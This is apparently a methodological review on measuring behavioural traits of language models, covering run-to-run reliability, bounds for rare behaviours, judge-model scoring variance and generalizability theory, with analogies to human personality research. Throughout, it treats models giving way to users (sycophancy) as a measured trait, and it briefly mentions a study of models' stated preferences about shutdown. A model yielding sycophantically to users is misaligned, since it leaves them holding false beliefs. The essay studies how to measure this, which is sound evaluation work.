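Suppose a model's readiness to give way has a true correlation of 0.5, across models, with some outcome of interest, such as how often users end a conversation believing something false. Random error in the trait score doesn't vary with the outcome, so it leaves the covariance between them unchanged. But it does increase the standard deviation of the score, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The observed correlation is therefore lower:

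observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If a trait's true correlation with an outcome is 0.5 and the outcome is measured without error, a trait score with a reliability of 0.3 has an expected observed correlation of 0.5 × √0.3 = 0.27. At a reliability of 0.81, the expected correlation is 0.45. A researcher who ran each prompt once might conclude that the trait barely predicts the outcome, when most of the shortfall from 0.5 comes from run error.

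In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers ran a small Gemma model 100 times on 293 words and computed the correlation they use to score models on the meaning of abstract concepts. The correlation was 0.322 using all 100 runs and averaged 0.309 across random sets of ten. By the formula above, the ten-run averages were about 92% as reliable as the 100-run average. The researchers conclude that using fewer runs lowers the correlation by about the same amount for all models and so doesn't affect their ranking. That would hold if all models were equally variable from run to run, but they ran only one model 100 times. A more variable model's correlation would fall further, and the model could drop in the ranking.

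More runs therefore raise the ceiling on validity. A score with a reliability of 0.3 can't be expected to correlate above 0.55 with anything, while at a reliability of 0.81 the ceiling is 0.90. But if the score measures the wrong thing and its true correlation with the outcome is zero, the expected correlation stays at zero however many runs are added.

Repeated estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tested two methods for estimating the probability that a small transformer produces a particular unlikely token, and compared the estimates with the true probabilities. Five repeated estimates for the same token were nearly identical, but the size of the error varied widely between tokens. With one of the methods, the errors had a standard deviation between 0.7 and 3.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or factors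 of about 5 to more than 1,000. Variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance of the error, so averaging more runs would have removed almost none of the error.

### Small pilots and rare behaviour

The formulas above require σ or p, which researchers usually estimate from a pilot. Small pilots give unreliable estimates, especially when a behaviour is common or rare. If the true rate is 0.9, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five runs will all show the behaviour. The estimated variance is then zero, and the researcher may conclude that the model always behaves this way and needs no more testing. The two-step procedure in *Position* would give such a prompt no further runs.

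*TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that an adaptive procedure can also allocate too many runs to items whose variance looked large by chance in the first few observations.

When Shen and colleagues allocated runs using raw pilot variances, the variance of the average fell by at most 8.5%, even though they tuned the procedure with hindsight. Their own method combines information from all the tasks, so when a task's pilot runs all agree, its estimated variance falls but does not reach zero.

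A simpler fix is to add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the pilot before estimating the rate. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, or 0.86, and the formula gives 49 runs for a standard error of 0.05. At the true rate of 0.9, 36 runs would be enough. The researcher does 13 more runs than necessary but avoids stopping at five.

When a study covers many prompts or axes, one statistical model can estimate all the variances together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit models of this kind in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. Their approach also estimates how much of the variance in the results comes from each source.

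Rare behaviours need a different target altogether. If a model does something on 1% of runs, the formula gives four runs for a standard error of 0.05. But four runs will show nothing 96% of the time, and an error of five percentage points is meaningless for a rate of one. A more useful question is what rate remains plausible after n runs with no occurrences. A behaviour with rate p stays hidden throughout n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

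upper limit = 3/n

Zero occurrences in 20 runs are compatible with a rate as high as about 15%, and zero in 100 with a rate as high as about 3%. A researcher who wants to rule out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence needs about 3,000 runs without an occurrence. Measuring a rare rate takes more runs than bounding it. The relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of occurrences, so a researcher needs about 100 occurrences to get within 10% of the true rate. If that rate is 1%, 100 occurrences take about 10,000 runs.

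### Dependent runs and early stopping

The standard error also assumes that the runs are independent, which answers within one conversation usually aren't. When the scores of any two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor on the right is 5.5, so the ten answers carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The variance never falls below ρσ², however many answers the researcher collects. If the answers are cached copies, ρ is 1 and ten runs provide no more information than one. Starting a new conversation for every run removes most of this problem.

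Żatuchin argues that even separate queries aren't fully independent, partly because each token in a reply depends on the earlier ones. Dependence within a reply doesn't make two replies alike, so this isn't a problem when each reply yields one score. His more important concern is that providers can change batching, compression or safety filters without announcing a new model version. Runs from one afternoon may then share conditions that no longer hold a week later. He recommends comparing scores from separate periods, which requires spreading the runs over time.

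Researchers can also bias a score by stopping when it looks settled. Suppose the true rate is again 0.9, and a researcher makes five runs, stops if they all agree, and otherwise makes fifteen more and averages all twenty. In 59% of cases, the researcher stops with a score of 1.0. In the other 41%, the first five runs include at least one exception, but the extra runs dilute it. Averaged over many such studies, the reported rate is 0.944 rather than 0.9, because the researcher adds runs only when the early score is low.

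The simplest way to avoid bias is to use the pilot only to choose n, then calculate the score from fresh runs. Discarding the pilot wastes some data, so Shen and colleagues keep it. They fix the pilot's weight in the final average before collecting any data, and give every task at least one fresh run. Because the weight doesn't depend on the results, the combined estimate is unbiased.

Plots that seem to show a score settling can mislead as well. Researchers often make them by drawing subsets from the runs they already have. If a study has ten runs, any two subsets of nine share at least eight runs, so their averages must be similar. These averages vary about a third as much as averages of nine independent runs would, and with all ten runs the spread is zero, however much the model's responses vary. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which studied how often AI search engines mention particular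 brands, used ten runs per prompt and notes this limitation in its own analysis. The Lecture Board plot largely avoids this problem because a subset of 50 is 1% of its 5,000 runs.

### When the average hides the behaviour

Suppose a judge rates how bluntly a model criticises a user's essay, on a scale from 1 to 7. The model is gentle in 25 of 50 runs, scoring 2 each time, and harsh in the other 25, scoring 6. The average of 4 is fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.28, but the model never gave a moderately blunt reply. More runs would only make the estimate of the average more precise, so the researcher should report the two clusters and how often each occurs.

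A second model that scores 4 every time would have the same average. Personality researchers have a similar problem with questionnaires. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* points out that two people whose behaviour varies by different amounts may choose the same number on a response scale and so look equivalent.

The psychologist William Fleeson developed a way to describe human traits when behaviour varies. Psychologists had argued for decades over whether traits exist, since the same person can be talkative at a party and silent in a seminar. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) describes studies in which participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. This produces a distribution of scores for each person on each trait.

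Fleeson found that a typical person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than average behaviour differed between people. It varied about as much as the person's emotions did. Yet when he averaged each person's behaviour over a week, the averages from different weeks typically correlated at around 0.9. He concludes that both sides of the argument over traits were right, because traits predict how someone acts on average very well but predict what they will do at a given moment poorly.

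The Spearman–Brown formula helps explain how both can be true. Fleeson cites older research in which behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. For a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a reliability of 0.9 for an average over 21 occasions, or three a day for a week. The figures come from different studies, so the match is only approximate.

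Fleeson also found stable differences between people in how much their behaviour varies. His original paper, *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), showed that variation in extraversion partly reflected how strongly a person reacted to relevant cues in the situation. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) later treated the distribution as the descriptive part of a trait, alongside an explanatory part.

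*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes the same approach for language models, on the grounds that some models' questionnaire scores vary much more than others' when researchers repeat the test. It contrasts a variance of 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness with 14.6 for Llama 3.1 8B's neuroticism. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different traits and different versions of the questionnaire.

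Fleeson's data also differ from repeated runs because his participants' situations changed. They moved between parties, seminars and quiet evenings, and much of their variation was probably a response to these changes. When a researcher repeats one prompt in fresh conversations, the situation stays the same, so the spread shows how much the model's answers to that prompt vary by chance, rather than how they change with circumstances. Many different prompts, sampled from the model's ordinary use, would give a closer equivalent of Fleeson's distribution. A researcher who has both kinds of spread should report them separately.

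For yes-or-no scores on a single prompt, the spread adds no information beyond the average, since a rate of 0.6 always has a variance of 0.24. For graded scores, the spread is worth reporting as a property of the model if it recurs. A researcher can check this by measuring the spread in two separate batches of runs and on several prompts to see whether the same models vary more each time. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used Levene's test, a standard test for differences in variance, to compare run-to-run variation in base and instruction-tuned models.

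Measuring the spread of a model's scores takes more runs than many studies use. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 35% with five runs and about 10% with 50. Five runs may be enough for a rough average, but they can't show that one model's scores vary more than another's unless the difference is very large. Studies should also say whether a "±" after a score is a standard error or a standard deviation, because the standard error shrinks with more runs, while the standard deviation approaches the model's actual spread.

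## How much of the variation comes from the scorer?

A program that compares a converted file with the correct one always gives identical outputs identical scores, but a judge model may score the same piece of advice differently the second time. Researchers usually score mechanical tasks with programs, because explicit rules determine the right answer, and judgment tasks with judge models, because several responses are defensible. So if a model's scores vary more on judgment tasks, the model may be less consistent on those tasks, or the judge may be adding the variation.

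Suppose a model keeps its answer in every run of two tasks. On one task, a program checks the answer, and the variance is zero. On the other, a judge misreads one reply in ten at random as giving way. Those scores average 0.1 with a variance of 0.09, the same as a perfect scorer would record for a model that gave way 10% of the time.

### Scoring the same replies again

Scoring the same replies repeatedly isolates the variation that comes from the scorer. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares two models' answers, at temperature zero. Between runs of the default setup, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie), but the overall score moved by about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

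Arena-Hard judges pick the better answer rather than score a trait, but their verdicts changed mostly in close calls, which trait judges also face. For prompts that were tied in one run, the verdict changed 43.4% of the time when Yorke compared other runs, against about 5% for prompts with a clear preference. Judgment tasks probably produce more borderline replies, so a judge that is consistent on plain refusals may be inconsistent on advice.

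A researcher can make a judge more repeatable without making it better. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and gave it fewer instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. This was partly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

Other judges have been even noisier, or their scores have varied far more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated calls on the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance in individual scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had a judge score the same outputs ten times and found standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. Across three different judges, the standard deviations were 0.100 to 0.221, or roughly 5 to 17 times the variance. Rerunning one judge would not reveal these differences between judges.

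### Separating the scorer from the run

To separate the scorer's variation from the model's, a researcher needs to run each prompt several times and have several judges score every run. One judge given differently worded instructions can stand in for several judges, but this only shows how much the wording affects the scores.

When two judges score the same replies to one prompt, each judge's scores vary across runs because the replies differ and because the judge makes random errors. These errors are unrelated between judges, so they don't contribute to the covariance between the two sets of scores. If one judge's scores have a variance of 0.15 and their covariance with the other's is 0.12, then 0.12 is run variance and the remaining 0.03 comes from that judge's random errors. This method fails when the judges share a mistake. If both mistake long replies for deferential ones, changes in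 length from run to run will look like changes in deference.

Averaging over runs then reduces one part of the error and averaging over scorers reduces another. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't affect comparisons between them. A judge that is harsh on one model in particular does, and the variance this produces is the model-by-scorer variance. With n runs and k scorers, each scoring every run,

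error variance = run variance/n + model-by-scorer variance/k

Suppose the run variance is 0.12 and the model-by-scorer variance is 0.08:

| Runs | Scorers | Calculation | Error variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.012 + 0.08 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0012 + 0.08 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.012 + 0.02 | 0.032 |

Starting from ten runs and one scorer, ninety more runs remove 0.011 of the error, while three more scorers remove 0.060. (The formula leaves out the judges' random errors, which shrink with the total number of judge calls.)

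Having four judges score each of ten runs takes 40 judge calls. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose in *CyclicJudge* that judges take turns, so that each run gets one score. In the example, twelve runs split evenly among four judges would need only 12 judge calls and have an error variance of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.030.

They tested the method with five models that also served as the judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, they collected ten responses per question and had all five judges score each one from 1 to 10. Their estimates for each model were:

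| Model | Run variance | Judge variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.266 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.503 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.339 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.000 | 0.435 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 0.427 |

Repeating the runs with one judge would correct almost nothing for Gemini and Claude. Some of the judge variance is general harshness, which cancels when the same judge scores every model, but much of it remains. In a single pass, the Qwen judge gave Qwen and Gemini the same score, 8.02, while the Claude judge gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 8.68. With five judge calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 20% when the judges took turns.

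Scorer variance also differs between kinds of task, which makes them harder to compare. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 replies to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between three judges, including how their scores varied with particular replies and instructions, made up 73% of the variance in the overall score. Repeat judge calls contributed less than 0.5%, because their noise averages out over many replies. Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, and found that the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

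In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the judge's identity explained 44% of the variance in scores on summarization and under 1% on translation. Translation scores bunched near the top of the scale, which left the judges little room to differ.

Scoring programs can distort variance too. One of Messing's MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before giving an answer. If he had counted these as wrong, the share of variance due to prompt wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%, and a formatting failure would have looked like instability in the model.

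### A judge can agree perfectly with itself and still be wrong

The pilot in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* covered 20 responses with eight checklist items each, and repeat scores were identical. Its reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a judge that approved everything would have had the same coefficient.

The paper recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions instead, and tests the idea by simulation. Each of 200 simulated studies scored 210 responses under three wordings. In one scenario, the judge always gave the same score under a given wording but changed its scores when the wording changed. Rescoring under one wording would again give a reliability of 1.000. Varying the wording gave an average reliability of 0.865 for scores from a single wording, with a variance of 0.177 due to wording. So the design can detect a problem that reruns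 miss. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the middle 90% of the simulated studies gave reliabilities from 0.667 to 0.988. Nobody has run this design on the paper's own judge.

Even a sound estimate of wording effects doesn't show how accurate the scorer is. The paper's main experiment used 210 short science answers built so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of how consistently checklist items rank responses, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A scorer that made no errors would therefore also get about 0.52, so the judge's coefficient is not evidence that it scored poorly.

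Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, because it showed that the judge credited 10.4% of absent items but missed only 0.1% of present ones. Errors in one direction like this bias a trait score, and averaging over more runs does not remove the bias.

### Judges agree on some traits and not on others

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured how well scorers agreed on traits. He gave 25 models 20 everyday prompts and ran each prompt five times, for 2,500 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on five traits, and no judge rated models from its own developer. Before collecting the data, Contreras set a minimum average correlation of 0.65 between judges.

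| Trait | Average correlation between judges | Met the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardedness (caution, refusing ambiguous requests) | 0.833 | Yes |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers of more help) | 0.659 | Yes |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging) | 0.527 | No |
| Boldness (originality, confidence, opinions) | 0.481 | No |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgment) | 0.324 | No |

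A profile with several axes may need more judges for some axes than for others. Contreras estimates the reliability of one judge's rating of one reply at 0.82 for guardedness and 0.31 for deference. By the Spearman–Brown formula, applied to judges instead of runs, one judge is enough to reach 0.80 on guardedness, but deference needs nine. With only one judge per reply, deference would seem to vary much more from run to run than guardedness, even if the models were equally steady on both.

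Averaging nine judges' scores would help only if the judges disagreed at random. Contreras suggests that they may define deferring differently. In that case, the average would be repeatable but would mix several concepts, and rewriting the definition would help more than using nine judges.

### Agreement between judges can hide a shared bias

Contreras also collected 906 ratings of 300 of the replies from 151 people, and had each model describe itself by answering 300 questionnaire items 30 times. The models' self-reported trait scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the two halves of the runs. Yet their correlation with human ratings of the same models averaged only 0.09 across the five traits. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably.

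For responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but 0.18 with the human ratings, even though the judges' and humans' ratings correlated 0.59 with each other. This suggests that judge models and the models they rate may share an idea of what a responsive assistant sounds like that people only partly share. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link between self-description and the judges' ratings.

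The evidence for this shared idea is fairly weak. If all three measures reflected a single trait, the correlation between self-description and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.32. The observed correlation is only 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. An earlier version of the analysis ruled out a single common trait, but Contreras later corrected an error in scoring the questionnaire and downgraded the finding to "suggestive". The human ratings were also noisy, with a reliability of 0.47. That noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.53 to about 0.36, which accounts for roughly half the gap between judges and humans.

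Still, this possibility matters for how researchers validate judges. Checking the judges against the models' self-descriptions would have seemed to support their responsiveness ratings, and adding more judges with the same bias would have made the scores look more reliable. The evidence that judges and people use different standards is clearer for verbosity, where the judges' ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Only ratings by people, or replies whose correct score is known in advance, can expose a bias that all the judges share.

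Program-based trait scores also need to be checked against human ratings. Contreras counted refusal phrases as an objective measure of guardedness, but the count correlated −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness. Although the program would return the same count every time, it apparently picked up polite deflections rather than caution, so he discarded the measure.

### What a study should report about its scorer

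Before readers can interpret a claim about response variance, they need to know:

- **what scored each axis in each task domain**, including the judge's version, instructions and temperature;
- **how often the score changes when the same scorer rates the same reply again**, for every setup, since Yorke's figure ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% with one judge model under different instructions;
- **how far different judges or wordings disagree about the same replies**, separately for each axis and domain;
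- **how often the scorer is wrong in each direction**, compared with human ratings or known answers.

An interval based only on reruns is too narrow because it leaves out differences between judges. Messing ran a simulation using human-voted matches between chatbots, with the average over three judges and five wordings as the target. With a sample of 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the target only 78% of the time. They did so more often with a sample of 100, because the larger sample had narrowed the interval around one judge's scores.

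A study that compares mechanical tasks with judgment tasks can also have the judge score the mechanical tasks, as an inexpensive control. The program's verdicts on those tasks are already available, so any extra variance in the judge's scores must come from the judge. Judges are less consistent on close calls, so this extra variance is probably the minimum they add on judgment tasks. If the difference in variance between the two kinds of task is no larger than that minimum, the study provides no evidence that the model itself is less steady on judgment tasks.

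## Why do repeats of one task not establish a trait?

A model's average score on one trivia question combines its general tendency to give way with an effect specific to that model and question, called their interaction. Repeating the question any number of times does not separate the two. Only adding other questions can reduce the interaction's influence, and the generalizability coefficient shows by how much.

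### How tasks and runs enter the coefficient

If every model does the same T tasks, with n runs of each, the generalizability coefficient of the average score is

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)/T + V(run error)/(T × n))

where each V is a variance component. Every new task brings a new interaction, which raises some models' scores and lowers others', so averaging over T tasks divides its variance by T. Repeating a task brings back the same interaction, which is why n doesn't appear in that term. Run error is new in every run, so it shrinks with the total number of runs.

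Suppose the components are 1 for models, 2 for the interaction and 3 for run error:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Calculation | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1/(1 + 2 + 3) | 0.17 |
| 1 | 30 | 1/(1 + 2 + 0.1) | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.1) | 0.77 |
| 30 | 1 | 1/(1 + 0.07 + 0.1) | 0.86 |

The last three designs all use 30 runs per model. With a single task, G can't exceed 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, however many runs the researcher adds.

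For a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more tasks is always better, as long as there is some interaction. But tasks take work to write and check. If adding a task takes c times the resources of running every model on it once, the best number of runs per task is √(c × V(run error)/V(interaction)). With c = 6 and the components above, this is √(6 × 1.5) = 3. The resources needed for ten tasks with three runs each would cover about thirteen tasks with one run each, but G would fall from 0.77 to 0.72.

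Thirty tasks with one run each gives the highest coefficient in the table, but the researcher can then estimate only the sum of the interaction and run error, which is 5. Large studies can have the same problem. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so its highest-order interaction cannot be separated from pure error.

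The sum of interaction and run error is enough to predict G for a larger number of tasks with one run each, because adding tasks reduces both parts in the same proportion. Choosing between more tasks and more repeats requires an estimate of each part. If 4.9 of the 5 were interaction, thirty runs of one task would give a G of only 0.17, whereas if 4.9 were run error, G would be 0.79. Running a random subset of the tasks twice would be enough to estimate the two parts separately.

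The formula applies to comparisons between models that did the same tasks. A question that makes every model give way more often shifts all the scores together and doesn't change the ranking. The difficulty of the questions does matter when a researcher compares a score with a fixed limit, such as giving way in under 10% of cases, because easy questions would let more models pass. The error must then include the task variance divided by T. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports both versions and calls the one with task variance Φ. If the task variance in the example were 4, ten tasks with three runs each would have a Φ of 1/(1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.59, compared with a G of 0.77.

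Prompt wordings, scaffolds and judges can each interact with the model in their own way, and adding more of one doesn't reduce the error from another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an extreme example, though it measures models' internals rather than their behaviour. With one prompt wrapper (the text placed around each item) and one sample of items, G was 0.018. Unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541.

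The study's 36 wrappers combined six versions of one part with six versions of another. Treating them as 36 independent wrappers gave the full design a coefficient of 0.629, but accounting for the shared parts lowered it to 0.257. A similar problem is likely to arise when a trait researcher builds 100 tasks from ten templates and ten topics.

### Which variation counts as signal

Now suppose a company will use a model for only one task, such as answering a standard question about refunds, and wants to know which model gives way least often there. A model's interaction with that task is part of what the company wants to measure. The signal is now 1 + 2 = 3, and only run error counts as noise:

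reliability for this task = 3/(3 + 3/n)

This gives 0.50 with one run, 0.75 with three, 0.91 with ten and 0.97 with thirty. But the same thirty runs have a G of only 0.32 as a measure of the general trait. Both figures are correct, so a study that reports a reliability of 0.97 needs to state whether that figure applies to the one task or to the general trait.

The right design depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Repeating one refund question can show whether a model gives way easily on that question, but a claim that it gives way easily in general requires many questions of different kinds. A claim about medical advice requires many medical questions, and the model's tendency to give way more on medical questions as a group is then part of what the researcher is measuring.

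Żatuchin's reliability of 0.96 shows that five runs are enough to measure how many brands a given model names in answer to a given question. Much of the signal comes from differences between the questions, so the 0.96 doesn't show that some models generally name more brands than others.

Hung's study of stated preferences is designed to measure the interaction between models and outcomes. A preference is a pattern across outcomes, such as ranking shutdown below some alternative, so a single average for each model would not capture it. The error in Hung's coefficient comes from changes in that pattern between prompt formats and from the remaining noise.

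Researchers who study people often treat the questions as fixed too. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) calculates reliability for 889 datasets this way and warns that the results are probably too high if the aim is to generalize to other questions. It cites an analysis of eight studies in which ignoring a similar interaction overstated reliability by a median of 0.04 and a mean of 0.09. A test with one task has no other tasks to average over, so the overstatement can be much larger, as the difference between 0.97 and 0.32 shows.

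### Mischel, Epstein and the consistency of behaviour

The debate over human traits that Fleeson addressed grew out of *Personality and Assessment*, in which Mischel (1968) reviewed the evidence that people's traits show up in their behaviour. Correlations rarely exceeded about 0.30, whether between a trait measure and behaviour in a particular situation or between behaviour in two situations. Mischel later wrote that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places". Since Hartshorne and May's studies of schoolchildren in 1928, they had assumed that people would keep much the same rank order on a trait such as conscientiousness across situations.

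In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Seymour Epstein replied that the low correlations came from relying on single acts, which many passing influences affect. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* reports that reliability rose in several kinds of data as he averaged over more occasions.

The two findings are compatible. With the components 1, 2 and 3, one run on one task has an expected correlation of 0.17 with one run on another. The average over thirty tasks, with one run each, has an expected correlation of 0.86 with the average over thirty other tasks. Mischel's evidence therefore establishes that one act is a poor guide to another act in a different situation, but not that people have no general tendencies.

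Epstein's evidence establishes that averages can be stable when single acts are not, but the meaning of that stability depends on which occasions were averaged. Suppose a student talks a lot in the same class every day and is silent everywhere else. Averages from odd and even days in that class would agree closely, but we could infer little from them about how talkative the student is at home. Averaging over days removes influences that change from day to day, but it keeps the student's particular reaction to that class.

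Repeating a prompt tests something close to what psychologists call temporal stability, while giving a model varied tasks tests what they call cross-situational consistency. In Mischel and Philip Peake's 1982 study of conscientiousness in college students, averaging over repeated occasions made behaviour look much more stable over time but barely raised consistency between situations. Fleeson's week-to-week correlations of about 0.9 may also partly reflect repeated situations, since people tend to encounter the same ones from one week to the next.

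The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* describes the situationists' position that a trait is useful only if it predicts behaviour, and that traits' ability to do so is severely limited. How limited it is depends on what one wants to predict. In the worked example, a researcher who knew every model's general tendency exactly could predict a single run on a new task with a correlation of only √0.17 = 0.41. The correlation with an average over thirty new tasks would be √0.86 = 0.93, in line with Fleeson's conclusion about people.

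Mischel later argued that the pattern of a person's behaviour across situations is stable and characteristic of that person. A child might be aggressive when teased by other children but not when scolded by an adult, and another child might show the opposite pattern. In terms of variance components, he treated the person-by-situation interaction as signal rather than error.

### A composite safety score from five models

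The components in the worked example are invented, but Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated real ones for safety scores. He tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four sets of questions about social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organize a model's calls into a larger process. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends the parts to separate calls and combines the answers. He collected 60,112 scored responses.

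The same change moved some models' scores in opposite directions. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an average over models would hide both effects.

Gringras then calculated G for a composite score that averages across the four benchmarks and four ways of answering. He left out Gemini 3 Pro because it had no usable sycophancy results, which left five models. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance. His estimates imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points for models' general safety levels and 8 or 9 points for the model-by-benchmark interaction.

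More repeats would hardly help here. Each combination of model, benchmark and scaffold already has about 650 responses on average, so run error can account for only about 1% of the error in the composite. Adding benchmarks would improve G. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for a design with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, and nearly all of the improvement comes from tripling the number of benchmarks. If his estimates are right, a G of 0.80 would require at least 48 benchmarks of a similar kind.

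### Why the interval is so wide

The interval from 0 to 0.879 is wide because G depends on how much models differ, and five models provide very little information about that. Anand points out that his error components have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, while the variance between systems has only one fewer than the number of systems. Gringras's five models therefore give four degrees of freedom for that variance.

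A rough calculation shows the effect. Gringras's results imply that the five models' average scores had a variance of about 0.00275. Interactions and noise would be expected to produce about 0.00206 of this even if the models had no general differences, which leaves 0.00069 for the trait:

G = 0.00069/0.00275 = 0.25

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from five values has a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, which here is 0.0010 to 0.0227. At the low end, the variance is smaller than the expected error, so the estimated trait variance would be negative and researchers would normally set it to zero. At the high end, G would be 1 − 0.00206/0.0227 = 0.91. This calculation treats the error as known exactly, but the result is close to Gringras's interval.

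He calculated his own interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing five models from the original five, with repetition allowed, and recalculating G each time. He drew 10,000 samples. Drawing more wouldn't narrow the interval, because five models can produce only 126 different combinations, but testing more models would. With twenty models and the same estimates, the rough method gives an interval from 0 to about 0.65.

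The point estimate also changes a lot with the choice of data and method. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, falls to 0 when the excluded data are included, and is 0.37 with a method that can include all six models. All three intervals include zero. Gringras concludes that the evidence doesn't support using one composite score to decide whether to deploy a model, but he doesn't claim that the score's reliability is zero.

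That conclusion is sound, but it is fairly weak evidence about whether each of the four behaviours is a trait. Avoiding stereotypes and resisting a user's pressure are different tendencies, so there was no strong reason to expect models to rank the same way on both. A low G for readiness to give way, measured over many kinds of sycophancy task, would be stronger evidence against a general trait.

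### Which agent behaviours carry over between tasks

Zhao and colleagues studied far more models and kinds of task. They gathered 345,667 agent trajectories from 21 benchmarks, then removed records that were too short or incomplete, or that came from unsuitable models. To allow comparisons across tasks, they kept only models with data in at least two of twelve task categories, such as software engineering, web use and dialogue. They also kept at most 30 trajectories per combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models.

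Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label what the agents did at each step, for example planning, reasoning or retrieving information. They calculated 211 features from these labels, such as how often one planning step followed another. They also used a word-counting program to measure 107 features of the agents' writing.

The adjustment for harness effects described earlier also covered task effects, and its statistical model included a term for each language model. Without this term, a harness used mainly by one talkative model would appear to cause talkativeness, and the adjustment would remove part of the trait. For the same reason, the analysis excluded harnesses that had run only one model.

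The adjusted features went through the three tests described earlier, in this order:

| Test | Threshold | Basis for the threshold | Features left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random halves of the trajectories agree within a task | 0.7 | A conventional minimum for reliability | 179 of 318 |
| Models rank similarly across tasks | 0.3 | Correlations in human personality research rarely exceed this | 118 |
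| Enough of the remaining variance lies between models | 0.10 | A conventional medium effect, and most features were near zero | 79 |

Of the 179 features that were repeatable within tasks, 118 also ordered models consistently enough across different kinds of task to pass a lenient test of generality. The other 61, about a third, failed that test, but a researcher who only repeated tasks would have accepted them.

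The features that passed also differ in how well they generalize across tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.71 for how often a model writes "we" but only 0.31 for how much of its activity is retrieving information. By the Spearman–Brown formula, applied to task categories instead of runs, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging over two categories for the first feature and nine for the second.

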